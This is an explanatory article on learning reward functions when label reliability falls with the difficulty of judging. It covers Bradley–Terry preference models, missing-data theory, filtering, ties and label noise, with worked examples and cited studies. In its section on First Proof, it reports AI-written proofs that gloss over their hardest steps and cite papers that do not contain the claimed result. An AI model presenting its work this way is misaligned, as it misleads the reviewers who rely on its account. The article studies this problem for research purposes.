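# Learning reward functions when label reliability depends on task difficulty

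## Reward models, preference labels and missing data

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good an AI output is. Developers train it on the judgements of evaluators, who may be people or other AI systems, and then use its scores where new judgements would cost too much. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three basic steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, they adjust the language model until its outputs score well. The resulting model is called the policy.

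The quality of a reward model's scores depends on the judgements it learns from, and evaluators judge some tasks better than others. Almost anyone can pick the better of two short factual answers, but far fewer people can pick the better of two long mathematical proofs, and they need hours to do it. So the labels tend to be worst, or absent, on the hardest tasks. Statisticians have long studied data whose gaps are not random, such as opinion polls that people with weak opinions tend not to answer, and their methods apply here too.

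### Learning from comparisons

The usual training example is a comparison, in which an evaluator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The question was who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the evaluator preferred that answer. Developers like comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write the ideal one.

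To turn choices into scores, developers most often use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are the two responses, and $r(x,a)$ is the number that the reward model assigns to response $a$. The left-hand side is the probability that an evaluator prefers $a$ to $b$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 in favour of $a$ gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so a reward of 4.2 can only be interpreted by comparing it with other rewards.

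The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points below. The larger loss produces a much larger update to the parameters. When the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, minimizing this loss is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

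The loss treats every label as correct, so a wrong label pushes the scores in the wrong direction. The formula also has no term for how hard a comparison is to judge. Ten evaluators may split five to five because two responses are equally good, or because one response contains a fatal error that half the evaluators missed. The data are the same in both cases, so the reward model will learn a score gap of about zero either way.

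### What makes an output hard to judge

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that evaluators work under time pressure and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Long technical outputs make both problems worse. In June 2026 the First Proof project, in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems, had 39 AI-written proofs to grade. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe recruiting 30 specialists and obtaining at least two reports on each proof. The referees repeatedly found that the proofs covered routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the result.

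A competent mathematician from another field, with an hour to check one of those proofs, which could run to twelve pages, can confirm the routine steps, which are fine. They will run out of time or knowledge at the step that determines whether the proof is correct, and will probably label it "correct" anyway.

Professional researchers also misjudge proofs. OpenAI at first believed its proof for problem 2 of an earlier batch was likely correct, but concluded it was wrong after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by the community (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

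The observed label is the verdict an evaluator gives. The ideal label is the verdict a fully informed and careful judge would give, and in many cases nobody learns it. Label reliability is the probability that the observed and ideal labels match for a given case. An evaluator who picks between two responses at random has a reliability of one half.

Difficulty here means how hard a case is to judge correctly, which can differ greatly from how hard the task is to perform. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859 when Levent Alpöge, working with the AI system Claude, released a proof in November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts how Lean's maintainers certified it within a day. Ordinary office work can be easier to do but harder to judge. In *GDPval* (2025),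 a benchmark of tasks from real occupations, experts took over an hour on average to grade one comparison and agreed with each other 71% of the time. If each comparison has a single ideal label, at least one expert is wrong in every disagreement, so at least one expert label in seven was wrong.

Part of the difficulty in judging a solution is finding its errors. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had the same AI model judge whole solutions to research-level problems and, separately, single proposed errors in them. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a randomly drawn bad item as more suspect than a randomly drawn good one, where 0.5 is guessing. It reached 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single errors. Checking a proposed error is far easier than finding one, and longer outputs mostly make the finding harder. Agreement between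 graders also depends on the question they are answering. In *IMProofBench* (2025), another benchmark of research-level proofs, graders of the same proofs agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was right, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty.

AI systems are producing more work of this kind. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called ProofCouncil solved 9 of 10 problems in First Proof's third batch, in October 2026. Every submission still needed two or three referees. Incorrect proofs could earn negative scores, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) interprets as accounting for the burden of reading them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect alignment research to become harder to supervise as AI agents grow more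 capable and their outputs more complex.

AI evaluators can reduce some of the need for human experts. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews of journal articles better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. But researchers still have to measure an AI evaluator's reliability case by case. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, needed 48 experts and more than 1,000 hours to do this for about 1,300 university-level proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the older models they tested as a judge, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

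### Why a label is missing

Some comparisons have no label, or none that can be trusted. The reason affects what a developer can conclude from the remaining comparisons. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out the conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to be missing, and statisticians still sort missing data into the three kinds that go back to that paper.

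We can define these kinds precisely using three variables. Let $R$ equal 1 if a comparison has a trustworthy label and 0 if it does not. Let $X$ be everything recorded about the comparison, such as its subject, its length and the reward model's two scores. Let $Y$ equal 1 if the reward model's ranking of the two responses disagrees with the ideal label, and 0 otherwise.

Labels are missing completely at random if $P(R=1)$ is the same for every comparison. Stef van Buuren's textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that runs out of batteries. Preference labels are missing completely at random if a developer sends a randomly drawn tenth of the comparisons to evaluators. The error rate on that tenth is then a fair estimate of the error rate on all the comparisons.

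Labels are missing at random if $P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1 \mid X)$. They may be missing more often for some kinds of comparison than for others, but among comparisons with the same recorded features, whether a label is missing does not depend on whether the reward model is right. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded AI proofs, only judges with the right qualifications graded undergraduate-level problems. The other judges' labels are therefore missing on these harder problems, but each problem's level is recorded. A developer with such data can measure the reward model's error at each level and weight the results by how common that level is. Developers can also guarantee that labels are missing at random by using only recorded features to decide which comparisons to label, as *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) does by design.

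If $R$ still depends on $Y$ after accounting for all of $X$, labels are missing not at random. In van Buuren's example, this happens when the scale fails more often under heavy objects. A single answer option in a labelling interface can produce the same pattern. Annotators for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could answer "Both bad / cannot judge", and a reward model plausibly also goes wrong on the comparisons that receive this answer.

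Careful quality control can also remove data in a way that depends on the label itself. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on AI-written research reports. AI judges scored the reports against detailed rubrics, then evaluators with PhD-level training checked the resulting groups and removed those where the human verdict diverged completely from the AI one. Suppose two pairs of reports have identical records, and the AI judge favours the first report in both. If the human evaluator agrees with the AI judge about only one pair, the other is removed solely because of the human verdict. This rule is reasonable for a benchmark that needs clean labels, but a reward model that shares the AI judge's mistakes will look better on the remaining pairs than it is.

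Filtering can remove much of the data. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test set drawn from the 39 First Proof solutions. Its makers discarded one system's error-ridden proofs, then kept only the 16 that every referee rated essentially flawless or every referee rated as needing major revisions. The second step removed proofs that needed only small repairs, as well as those that divided the referees.

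The term "missing at random" can mislead because it suggests that labels go missing purely by chance. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that statisticians had also used it inconsistently, so the equation is a safer guide to its meaning. The labelled data alone cannot confirm the assumption, because checking it would require the missing labels. A second condition, positivity, is also needed, which means that every kind of comparison must have some chance of getting a label. If either condition fails, no method can guarantee unbiased estimates without further assumptions or information, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) notes.

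### Ten thousand comparisons

Suppose a developer has to choose between two reward models, A and B, and has held out 10,000 comparisons from their training to test them. Held-out comparisons are the standard check, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends them over interpreting the raw scores. The developer wants to know each model's reward-model error, the share of comparisons in which the model prefers (scores higher) the response that the ideal label ranks lower.

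Of the 10,000 comparisons, 80% are supported cases, such as short factual questions or code that comes with tests. The developer can get trustworthy labels for comparisons of this kind and so can measure error. The other 20% are unsupported cases. These are long proofs and research reports for which no trustworthy labels are available, so positivity fails by definition.

| | Error on 8,000 supported cases | Error on 2,000 unsupported cases |
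|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 8% (640 errors) | unknown |
| Reward model B | 11% (880 errors) | unknown |

The developer will accept at most 15% error overall, or 1,500 errors in the 10,000. Overall error is a weighted average:

$$\text{overall error} = 0.8 \times \text{error on supported cases} + 0.2 \times \text{error on unsupported cases}$$

The supported cases contribute 6.4 percentage points for A and 8.8 for B. With 8,000 cases sampled, each measured error rate has a sampling error of well under one percentage point either way. A larger sample of the same kind would reduce that error but provide no information about the 2,000 cases.

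The 8% and 11% error rates may not hold for the unsupported cases. If they did, both reward models would pass and A would win, but the research-report benchmark gives a reason for doubt. Reward models of the standard scoring type do well on ordinary tests, yet the best one that Liu and colleagues tried picked the wrong report in about 32% of pairs, all of which had survived the human check. That figure comes from other models and other data, so the developer can't assume it applies to A and B. What can the developer say about their error on the unsupported 20%?

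## Telling apart absent, wrong and impossible labels

How to handle hard cases depends on why they lack trustworthy labels. Suppose a developer has three pairs of long proofs. The first has no label because nobody sent it to an evaluator. The second has a label from an evaluator who skimmed both proofs and picked the more fluent one. The third comes from a field so narrow that the developer can't find anyone able to judge it. The developer might call all three pairs "hard", but a fix for one won't help with the other two.

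Absent labels create a selection problem. The labelled comparisons may be easier than the unlabelled ones, so the error measured on them may be too low. The best remedy is to label a random sample of the unlabelled comparisons. If that costs too much, the developer can model which comparisons get labelled, as Heckman's correction does.

Wrong labels are a misclassification problem. They can occur even when no labels are missing, and collecting more from the same evaluators would reduce random variation but repeat the same mistakes. To find out how often the evaluators are wrong, the developer has to check some of their labels against trustworthy ones.

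When no available evaluator can judge a kind of comparison, the overlap condition fails. Overlap is another name for positivity. It requires

$$P(R=1 \mid X=x) > 0$$

for every kind of comparison $x$ that the developer cares about, where $R=1$ means that a comparison has a trustworthy label. The usual correction for uneven labelling shows why this matters. It gives each labelled comparison a weight of $1/P(R=1 \mid X)$. If one comparison in ten has a label, each label counts ten times. If one in a thousand has a label, each counts a thousand times and the estimate becomes very noisy. If none has a label, there is nothing to weight.

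Reweighting the 8,000 supported cases therefore cannot reveal the error on the 2,000 unsupported ones. The developer has to assume something about how the two groups are related, accept a range of possible errors, or find a new way of judging. A new way of judging can restore overlap. For example, someone could rewrite a proof in Lean so that a computer can check it.

Taken literally, the condition fails for almost every comparison, because no two long proofs are identical. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore proposes a weaker version, latent positivity, which requires only the features that affect the reward, such as topic, tone and correctness, to appear in every combination. This still fails if two features always occur together, for example if every answer on a professional topic is formal, or if the cases covered by the data contain only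 errors that a quick check would find. In the second case, the reward model has not been trained to recognise a subtle gap in a twelve-page proof. Many reward functions would fit its training data equally well but score such a proof differently, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learned rewards as underdetermined outside the coverage of the data.

One dataset can have several of these problems. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates them for data used to build decision-support tools. A court learns whether a defendant is re-arrested while on bail only if a judge grants bail, so the label is absent for everyone else. Re-arrest is also an imperfect proxy for reoffending, so the labels that exist can be wrong. A better proxy would still not show what detained defendants would have done, and releasing more of them would not make re-arrest a better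 proxy. In this framework, ratings by human annotators have only measurement error, because a rating doesn't change the thing rated. But preference datasets also have selection problems, because developers choose which comparisons to label and which labels to keep.

### How ordinary pipelines lose hard cases

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five evaluators rated each comparison on a six-point scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better. The scale had no midpoint, so evaluators could not call a tie, but they could answer that neither response was valid. The team removed any comparison that even one evaluator marked this way. It then kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those were more than two points apart. It averaged the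 three ratings, and did not train reward models on comparisons whose average rounded to zero.

Each step is sensible if the goal is clean data, but the filter removes comparisons regardless of why the evaluators disagreed. Wang and colleagues give two possible reasons for a large disagreement: the task was too subjective, or the evaluators missed something important. If the task was subjective, there may be no single ideal label, and dropping the comparison loses little. If some evaluators missed an error, the ideal label exists and training the reward model badly needs it.

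Agreement filters can remove a lot of data. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier Nvidia dataset, excluded about half of all annotations. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair, disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of pairs, even after setting aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or a slight difference.

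Some arithmetic shows which comparisons survive. Suppose three evaluators label each comparison independently, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts.

| Reliability of each evaluator | Comparisons kept | Kept labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 28% | 23% |
| 40% | 28% | 77% |

If three independent evaluators are each right on 90% of easy comparisons and 60% of hard ones, a filter that keeps only unanimous labels removes most of the hard comparisons. This biases the data toward easy comparisons, and nearly a quarter of the surviving hard labels are still wrong. Real evaluators share blind spots, so they agree on wrong labels more often than this calculation implies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) warns that the pairs its pipeline discarded were not all incorrect or useless, and reports better performance after re-annotating discarded data.

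Developers can avoid evaluators by training on tasks with checkable answers. In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) assembled mathematics problems for reinforcement learning and required an answer that a program could check, such as a number or formula, "not a proof". Their proof filter matched 40,509 problems, three-quarters of them from a single collection of olympiad problems. All the filters together kept 54% of a large set of grade-school problems but only 22% of the olympiad collection. For the largest sources, they also required that one of two Llama models reach the stated answer at least once. This removes problems with wrong answer keys, but they acknowledge that the models very likely can't solve the most difficult problems, which would then be removed even if their answer keys were correct.

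*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) still used this approach. It removed questions containing words such as "How" and "Explain" from its training set because the answers may be hard to verify objectively. It also removed problems that strong models never solved. A checkable answer does not guarantee a correct label for the whole solution. Shao, Luo and Lu (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, point out that a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and that many theorem-proving tasks have no final answer to check.

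### Ties and forced choices

Ties are common when evaluators can declare them. They make up 26% of annotations in the version of MultiPref used by *ResponseRank* (2025), which ignores them in training and testing. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each response, then discards pairs whose votes are evenly split.

A tie between two responses may mean that the query was easy. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. In these datasets, 30–40% of comparisons were ties. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of 3,000 queries from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely on queries rated 0, probably because both models got them right, and no other difficulty rating made a significant difference. However, the ratings measure how hard a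 query is to answer, so they provide little evidence about ties on responses that are hard to judge.

What happens to a reward model if evaluators may not declare a tie? Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked this out using a 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\Delta$ be the true reward gap, $r(x,a) - r(x,b)$. An evaluator who is free to declare a tie prefers $a$ with probability

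$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + \theta}$$

and prefers $b$ with probability $1/(1+\theta e^{\Delta})$. The remaining probability is that of a tie. The parameter $\theta$ is at least 1, and larger values mean more ties. At $\theta = 1$ there are none, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Now suppose that evaluators must choose, and pick at random whenever they would have declared a tie. With unlimited data, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model learns the gap

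$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-\Delta}}$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $\Delta$, and its magnitude is at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$. Forced choice therefore shrinks every gap without reversing its sign.

Dropping ties has the opposite effect. Under the same model, the remaining comparisons make the better response look like a more certain winner than it is, so the learned gap is too large. For a true gap of 2.20, the results are:

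| $\theta$ | Share of ties | Gap learned from forced choices | Gap learned with ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 13% | 2.02 | 2.74 |
| 5 | 34% | 1.45 | 3.39 |

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) found a similar pattern in real comparisons of AI models. Ties were concentrated where the two models were nearly even, and counting them instead of discarding them reduced the estimated margin between the models.

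In this model, ties are most common between equally good responses, where their share is $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$. To match the overall share of 30–40% in the Chatbot Arena data, $\theta$ must therefore be about 2 or more.

The assumption that evaluators break ties at random matters more than the exact value of $\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 2 and evaluators always break ties in favour of the longer response. When two responses are equally good, evaluators will choose the longer one two-thirds of the time, and the reward model will learn a reward gap of 0.69 that reflects only length.

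Correcting for the shrinkage appears to help. With $\theta$ set to 5, the correction raised a small model's test accuracy from 53% to 60% on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The evidence for training on ties directly is weaker, because Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human labels with ties. They used two AI models to label ties among more than 160,000 comparisons. One labeled 847 as ties and the other 3,553, both far smaller shares than the human rates above.

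### How wrong labels shrink or reverse a reward gap

If the ideal label favours response $a$ in 900 of 1,000 similar comparisons and response $b$ in the other 100, the ideal preference probability is 0.9 and the Bradley–Terry gap is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. Flipping 30% of the labels at random leaves 630 of the 900 labels for $a$ and turns 30 of the labels for $b$ into labels for $a$. The observed probability is then 0.66, and the learned gap is $\log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66$. If 60% of the labels are flipped instead, $a$ wins only 360 + 60 = 420 comparisons and the gap is $-0.32$, so the reward model scores the worse response higher.

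In general, if $p$ is the ideal probability, $e$ the share of labels flipped and $q$ the observed probability, then

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

An error rate below one half shrinks the gap, a rate of exactly one half erases it, and a higher rate reverses it. Evaluators who guess at random are wrong half the time, so random errors can shrink or erase the gap but not reverse it. Evaluators who are wrong more often than that must be responding to something misleading, such as a confident tone.

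Shrinkage can be harmful even when the ranking stays correct. If labels are perfect on easy tasks and wrong 30% of the time on hard ones, the same improvement in quality earns a policy 2.20 points on an easy task and 0.66 on a hard one. Training will then favour improvement on easy tasks.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested random flips by training reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels swapped. The average gap halved at 16% swapped labels for a small model and at 33% for a larger one. The formula gives 19% for a gap of 2.20 and never more than 25%, so the larger model's gap shrank less than the formula predicts. Accuracy fell only slightly at first, by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swapped labels. This is expected, because accuracy depends on which response scores higher and not on the size of the gap, so a developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss the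 shrinking gap.

Wu also compared two ways of swapping 30% of the labels. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest reward gaps changed the smaller model's preferred response in 23% of cases, while swapping them on the pairs with the smallest gaps changed it in 40%. The same number of errors therefore did much more harm when concentrated on close pairs than on clear ones. However, a pair with a small gap isn't necessarily hard to judge, since the two responses may be about equally good.

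An average error rate can hide a group of comparisons that evaluators get wrong more often than right. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the preferences in HH-RLHF are noisy. If that rate applied to every comparison, the labels would shrink the gap between the two responses but not reverse it. The average would also be 39% if evaluators had an error rate of 34% on four-fifths of the comparisons and 59% on the rest, but their labels would then reverse the gap on the remaining fifth.

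Whether the reward model learns such a reversal depends on whether it can recognise the hard comparisons. Suppose 80% of comparisons have perfect labels and 20% have labels that are wrong 60% of the time. A reward model that can't tell the two groups apart will fit the overall probability of 0.80 and learn a gap of 1.41 for both, which has the right sign. A more capable reward model that can tell them apart will fit the labels better, learning 2.20 on the easy group and $-0.32$ on the hard one. It does worse than the first model on the hard group because its gap there has the wrong sign.

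### When recording difficulty is enough

Recording how hard each comparison is to judge can correct for selection in which comparisons get labelled. Suppose a developer has 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard comparisons, and the reward model is wrong on 5% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The developer labels a random 800 of the easy comparisons and a random 100 of the hard ones. The raw error on the 900 labelled comparisons is 6.7%. Weighting each group by its true size gives the correct error, 12.5%. This works because chance alone decided which comparisons got a label within each level of difficulty, so labels are missing at random.

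The same calculation fails if evaluators skip exactly the comparisons where a wrong answer looks convincing. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 hard comparisons contain such an answer, and the reward model gets 60% of them wrong. It gets 10% of the other 800 wrong, so its error on all the hard comparisons is still 20%. If evaluators skip the 200, or a filter removes them because the evaluators disagreed, the developer will measure 10% on the hard group and 7.5% overall. All 1,000 comparisons are recorded only as "hard", so the developer can't use the record to separate the 200 from the rest. A more detailed record would help only if it included what makes the answers convincing.

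If evaluators label those 200 comparisons wrongly instead of skipping them, no labels are missing and there is nothing to reweight. *TuringQ* (2024), a benchmark on the theory of computation, gives an example of wrong labels from an older AI grader. Human graders gave AI answers an average of 49% on the hardest questions and 90% on the easiest. The AI grader, which tended to reward complex answers even when they were partly wrong, gave 78% on the hardest and 69% on the easiest. A developer who had the difficulty ratings but only the AI's grades would have concluded that the answers improved as the questions got harder.

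Many datasets don't record enough to check any of this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that they often lack detailed logs of which evaluators did which tasks. These logs matter because evaluators may differ in ways that also affect their preferences. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer answers full of jargon. If the data don't show who is an expert, a reward model can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the person.

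### Comparisons with no ideal label

All of this assumes that an ideal label exists, even if the recorded label is missing or wrong. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the same happens in RLHF. In the PRISM dataset, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In a dataset of harm ratings, another annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a similar request in different words. Filtering out the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

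In Wu's study, fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses, and on some trials the next page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant praised the swapped response as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. If preferences are this fragile, there may be no stable preference for a label to match, in which case label reliability has no meaning.

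For many hard cases this objection fails, because the ideal label doesn't depend on what the evaluator prefers. If a referee accepts a proof on Monday and rejects it on Friday, the proof is still either valid or invalid, so this kind of inconsistency is evidence of misclassification. Some of the most striking inconsistencies also occur on low-stakes content such as greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

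The objection is much stronger for questions of value. One PRISM annotator scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at both 87 and 54. The answer could be balanced or evasive, and more time or expertise wouldn't settle which. A fully informed judge might accept either ranking. Such comparisons have more than one acceptable label, and evaluators can report all of them if the interface allows it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish the options a rater would endorse after careful thought from the single option a form forces them to pick. They prove that even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices reveal these sets of acceptable options only if the form has a separate option for every possible set. For example, a form with "yes" and "no" also needs a "maybe" for cases where both are reasonable.

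These comparisons do not invalidate the error measure in the running example. If the ideal judge would accept either ranking, neither response ranks lower, so the reward model can't make an error. If 300 of the 2,000 unsupported cases were like this, the reward model could be wrong on at most 1,700 of them. An upper limit of 2,000 errors would be too pessimistic but still valid.

When evaluators split evenly on a comparison, it may have no ideal label, or half of them may have missed an error. Asking the same person twice can expose unstable answers, but a convincing wrong proof may fool that person both times. A better test is to give evaluators more time, more expertise or a list of suspected errors. If their verdicts then converge for reasons that hold up to checking, the comparison probably has an ideal label.

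## Measuring difficulty and evaluator error

Extra time and expertise can settle a disputed comparison, but developers can't provide them for every case. Methods that need less of both can help identify which cases are hard to judge and estimate how often evaluators get them wrong. These methods have to work without ideal labels, and most of them fail when a wrong answer convinces everyone.

### Measures of difficulty

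Once several people have labelled each case, researchers can measure disagreement between them without collecting more labels. However, disagreement doesn't reveal mistakes that all of the evaluators make. Evaluators also disagree about pairs of equally good responses, which aren't hard to judge correctly because neither choice is wrong.

Stated confidence can be collected from a single evaluator. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' confidence in their own answers with how often those answers were right. More confident answers were generally more accurate, but on a benchmark that includes images, all eight models were overconfident on average, one by 59.6 percentage points. A developer can still estimate accuracy by sorting cases into groups by confidence and checking a random sample from each group. This estimate is valid even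 if the confidence figures are wrong. With 200 checked answers, the method estimated one model's accuracy with a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. But stated confidence can't identify the individual cases where an evaluator is sure and wrong.

Time taken has a similar weakness. An evaluator who notices a suspicious step in a proof will spend longer on it, while one who misses it will finish early, so cases with unnoticed errors may look easy. Long times can also reflect slow reading or routine checking.

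Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, though developers can easily record it before anyone judges the case. A long proof full of standard calculations may be easier to judge than a one-page proof with a subtle gap. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge the one screenshot that showed whether a computer task had succeeded. Adding other screenshots from the same task made the verdicts worse, but adding the same amount of meaningless image noise did not, so the harm came from distracting content rather than length.

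Model success rate is the share of sampled answers that a model gets right. It requires tasks with checkable answers, and it measures how hard a task is to perform, which can be a misleading guide to how hard the task is to judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows this using AgentRewardBench, a benchmark in which AI agents attempt tasks on websites and experts judge the results. On tasks that no other agent had solved, AI judges wrongly accepted 12.4% of failed attempts. On tasks that at least one other agent had solved, they accepted 23–26%. The harder tasks were easier to judge, perhaps because failures on them were more obvious. Success rates also depend on who attempts the task, and difficulty for humans correlates only weakly with difficulty for models.

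### Difficulty labels that change on re-measurement

Model success rate is unstable even as a measure of how hard a task is to perform. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* with a small language model and 1,023 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. They called a problem hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. They then repeated the procedure with the same model and new answers, and measured agreement between the two sets of hard problems as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either set.

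| Answers sampled per problem | Predicted agreement | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | – |
| 16 | 0.73 | – |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 | – |

If two runs each label 100 problems as hard, a score of 0.63 means they share only about 77 of them. The instability comes from problems near the threshold. With eight answers, one correct answer already gives a success rate of 12.5%, so a problem counts as hard only if all eight are wrong. This happens 43% of the time for a problem with a true success rate of 10%, and 17% of the time for one with a true rate of 20%.

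The rule for combining several measurements mattered even more. An earlier study had identified problems that a model sometimes solved but supposedly could not learn from. Chakma and colleagues applied its method to five training runs, starting from the same 292 hard problems. The original rule excluded a problem if any run never produced a correct answer, which left 74 problems. Excluding a problem only if none of the five runs produced one left 228. The model later solved 116 of the 218 problems that the original rule had excluded, each at least once in 128 attempts.

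Combining all the sampled answers into one estimate improves agreement. With 128 answers per problem, the combined estimate gave an agreement of 0.88, while splitting the answers into four blocks and requiring every block to label the problem as hard gave 0.79.

These figures come from one small model and one set of problems, and they would change if fewer problems were near the threshold. Unstable labels also do not necessarily ruin training. Two selection rules that removed very different amounts of useful training signal produced models with accuracies within one percentage point of each other, although the experiment could not reliably detect differences that small. Unstable labels are a more serious problem for a developer who weights labelled comparisons by recorded difficulty, because if the "easy" group contains many hard cases, weighting by group will only partly correct for the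 missing labels.

### How far evaluation worsens on hard cases

For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on computers and phones. Three annotators independently judged whether each attempt had succeeded. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the attempt together and gave the final verdict. The team then selected 284 hard attempts, mostly from those the annotators had disagreed on, and tested 27 AI models as judges. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, and GPT-4o, a much older model, was near the bottom.

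| AI judge | All 1,019 attempts | 284 hard attempts | Other 735 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | about 97% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 39.4% | about 97% |

The last column follows from the other two. The two judges are almost equally accurate on the ordinary attempts, but their accuracy differs by 30 percentage points on the hard ones. A developer who tested them only on ordinary attempts would have no reason to prefer either one. The developer choosing between reward models A and B has the same problem.

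Part of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy comes from the makeup of the hard set, in which 70% of attempts are failures, compared with 57% overall. GPT-4o accepts nearly every attempt, and it caught only 17% of the hard failures. A judge that always answered "failed" would score about 70% on the hard set, as well as Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus also became worse at recognising both outcomes, identifying about 70% of successes and 70% of failures on the hard set, compared with 91% and 89% overall.

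The hard set may also leave out some of the hardest cases. If all three annotators made the same mistake about an attempt, their unanimous verdict became the official one, and the attempt probably never entered the hard set.

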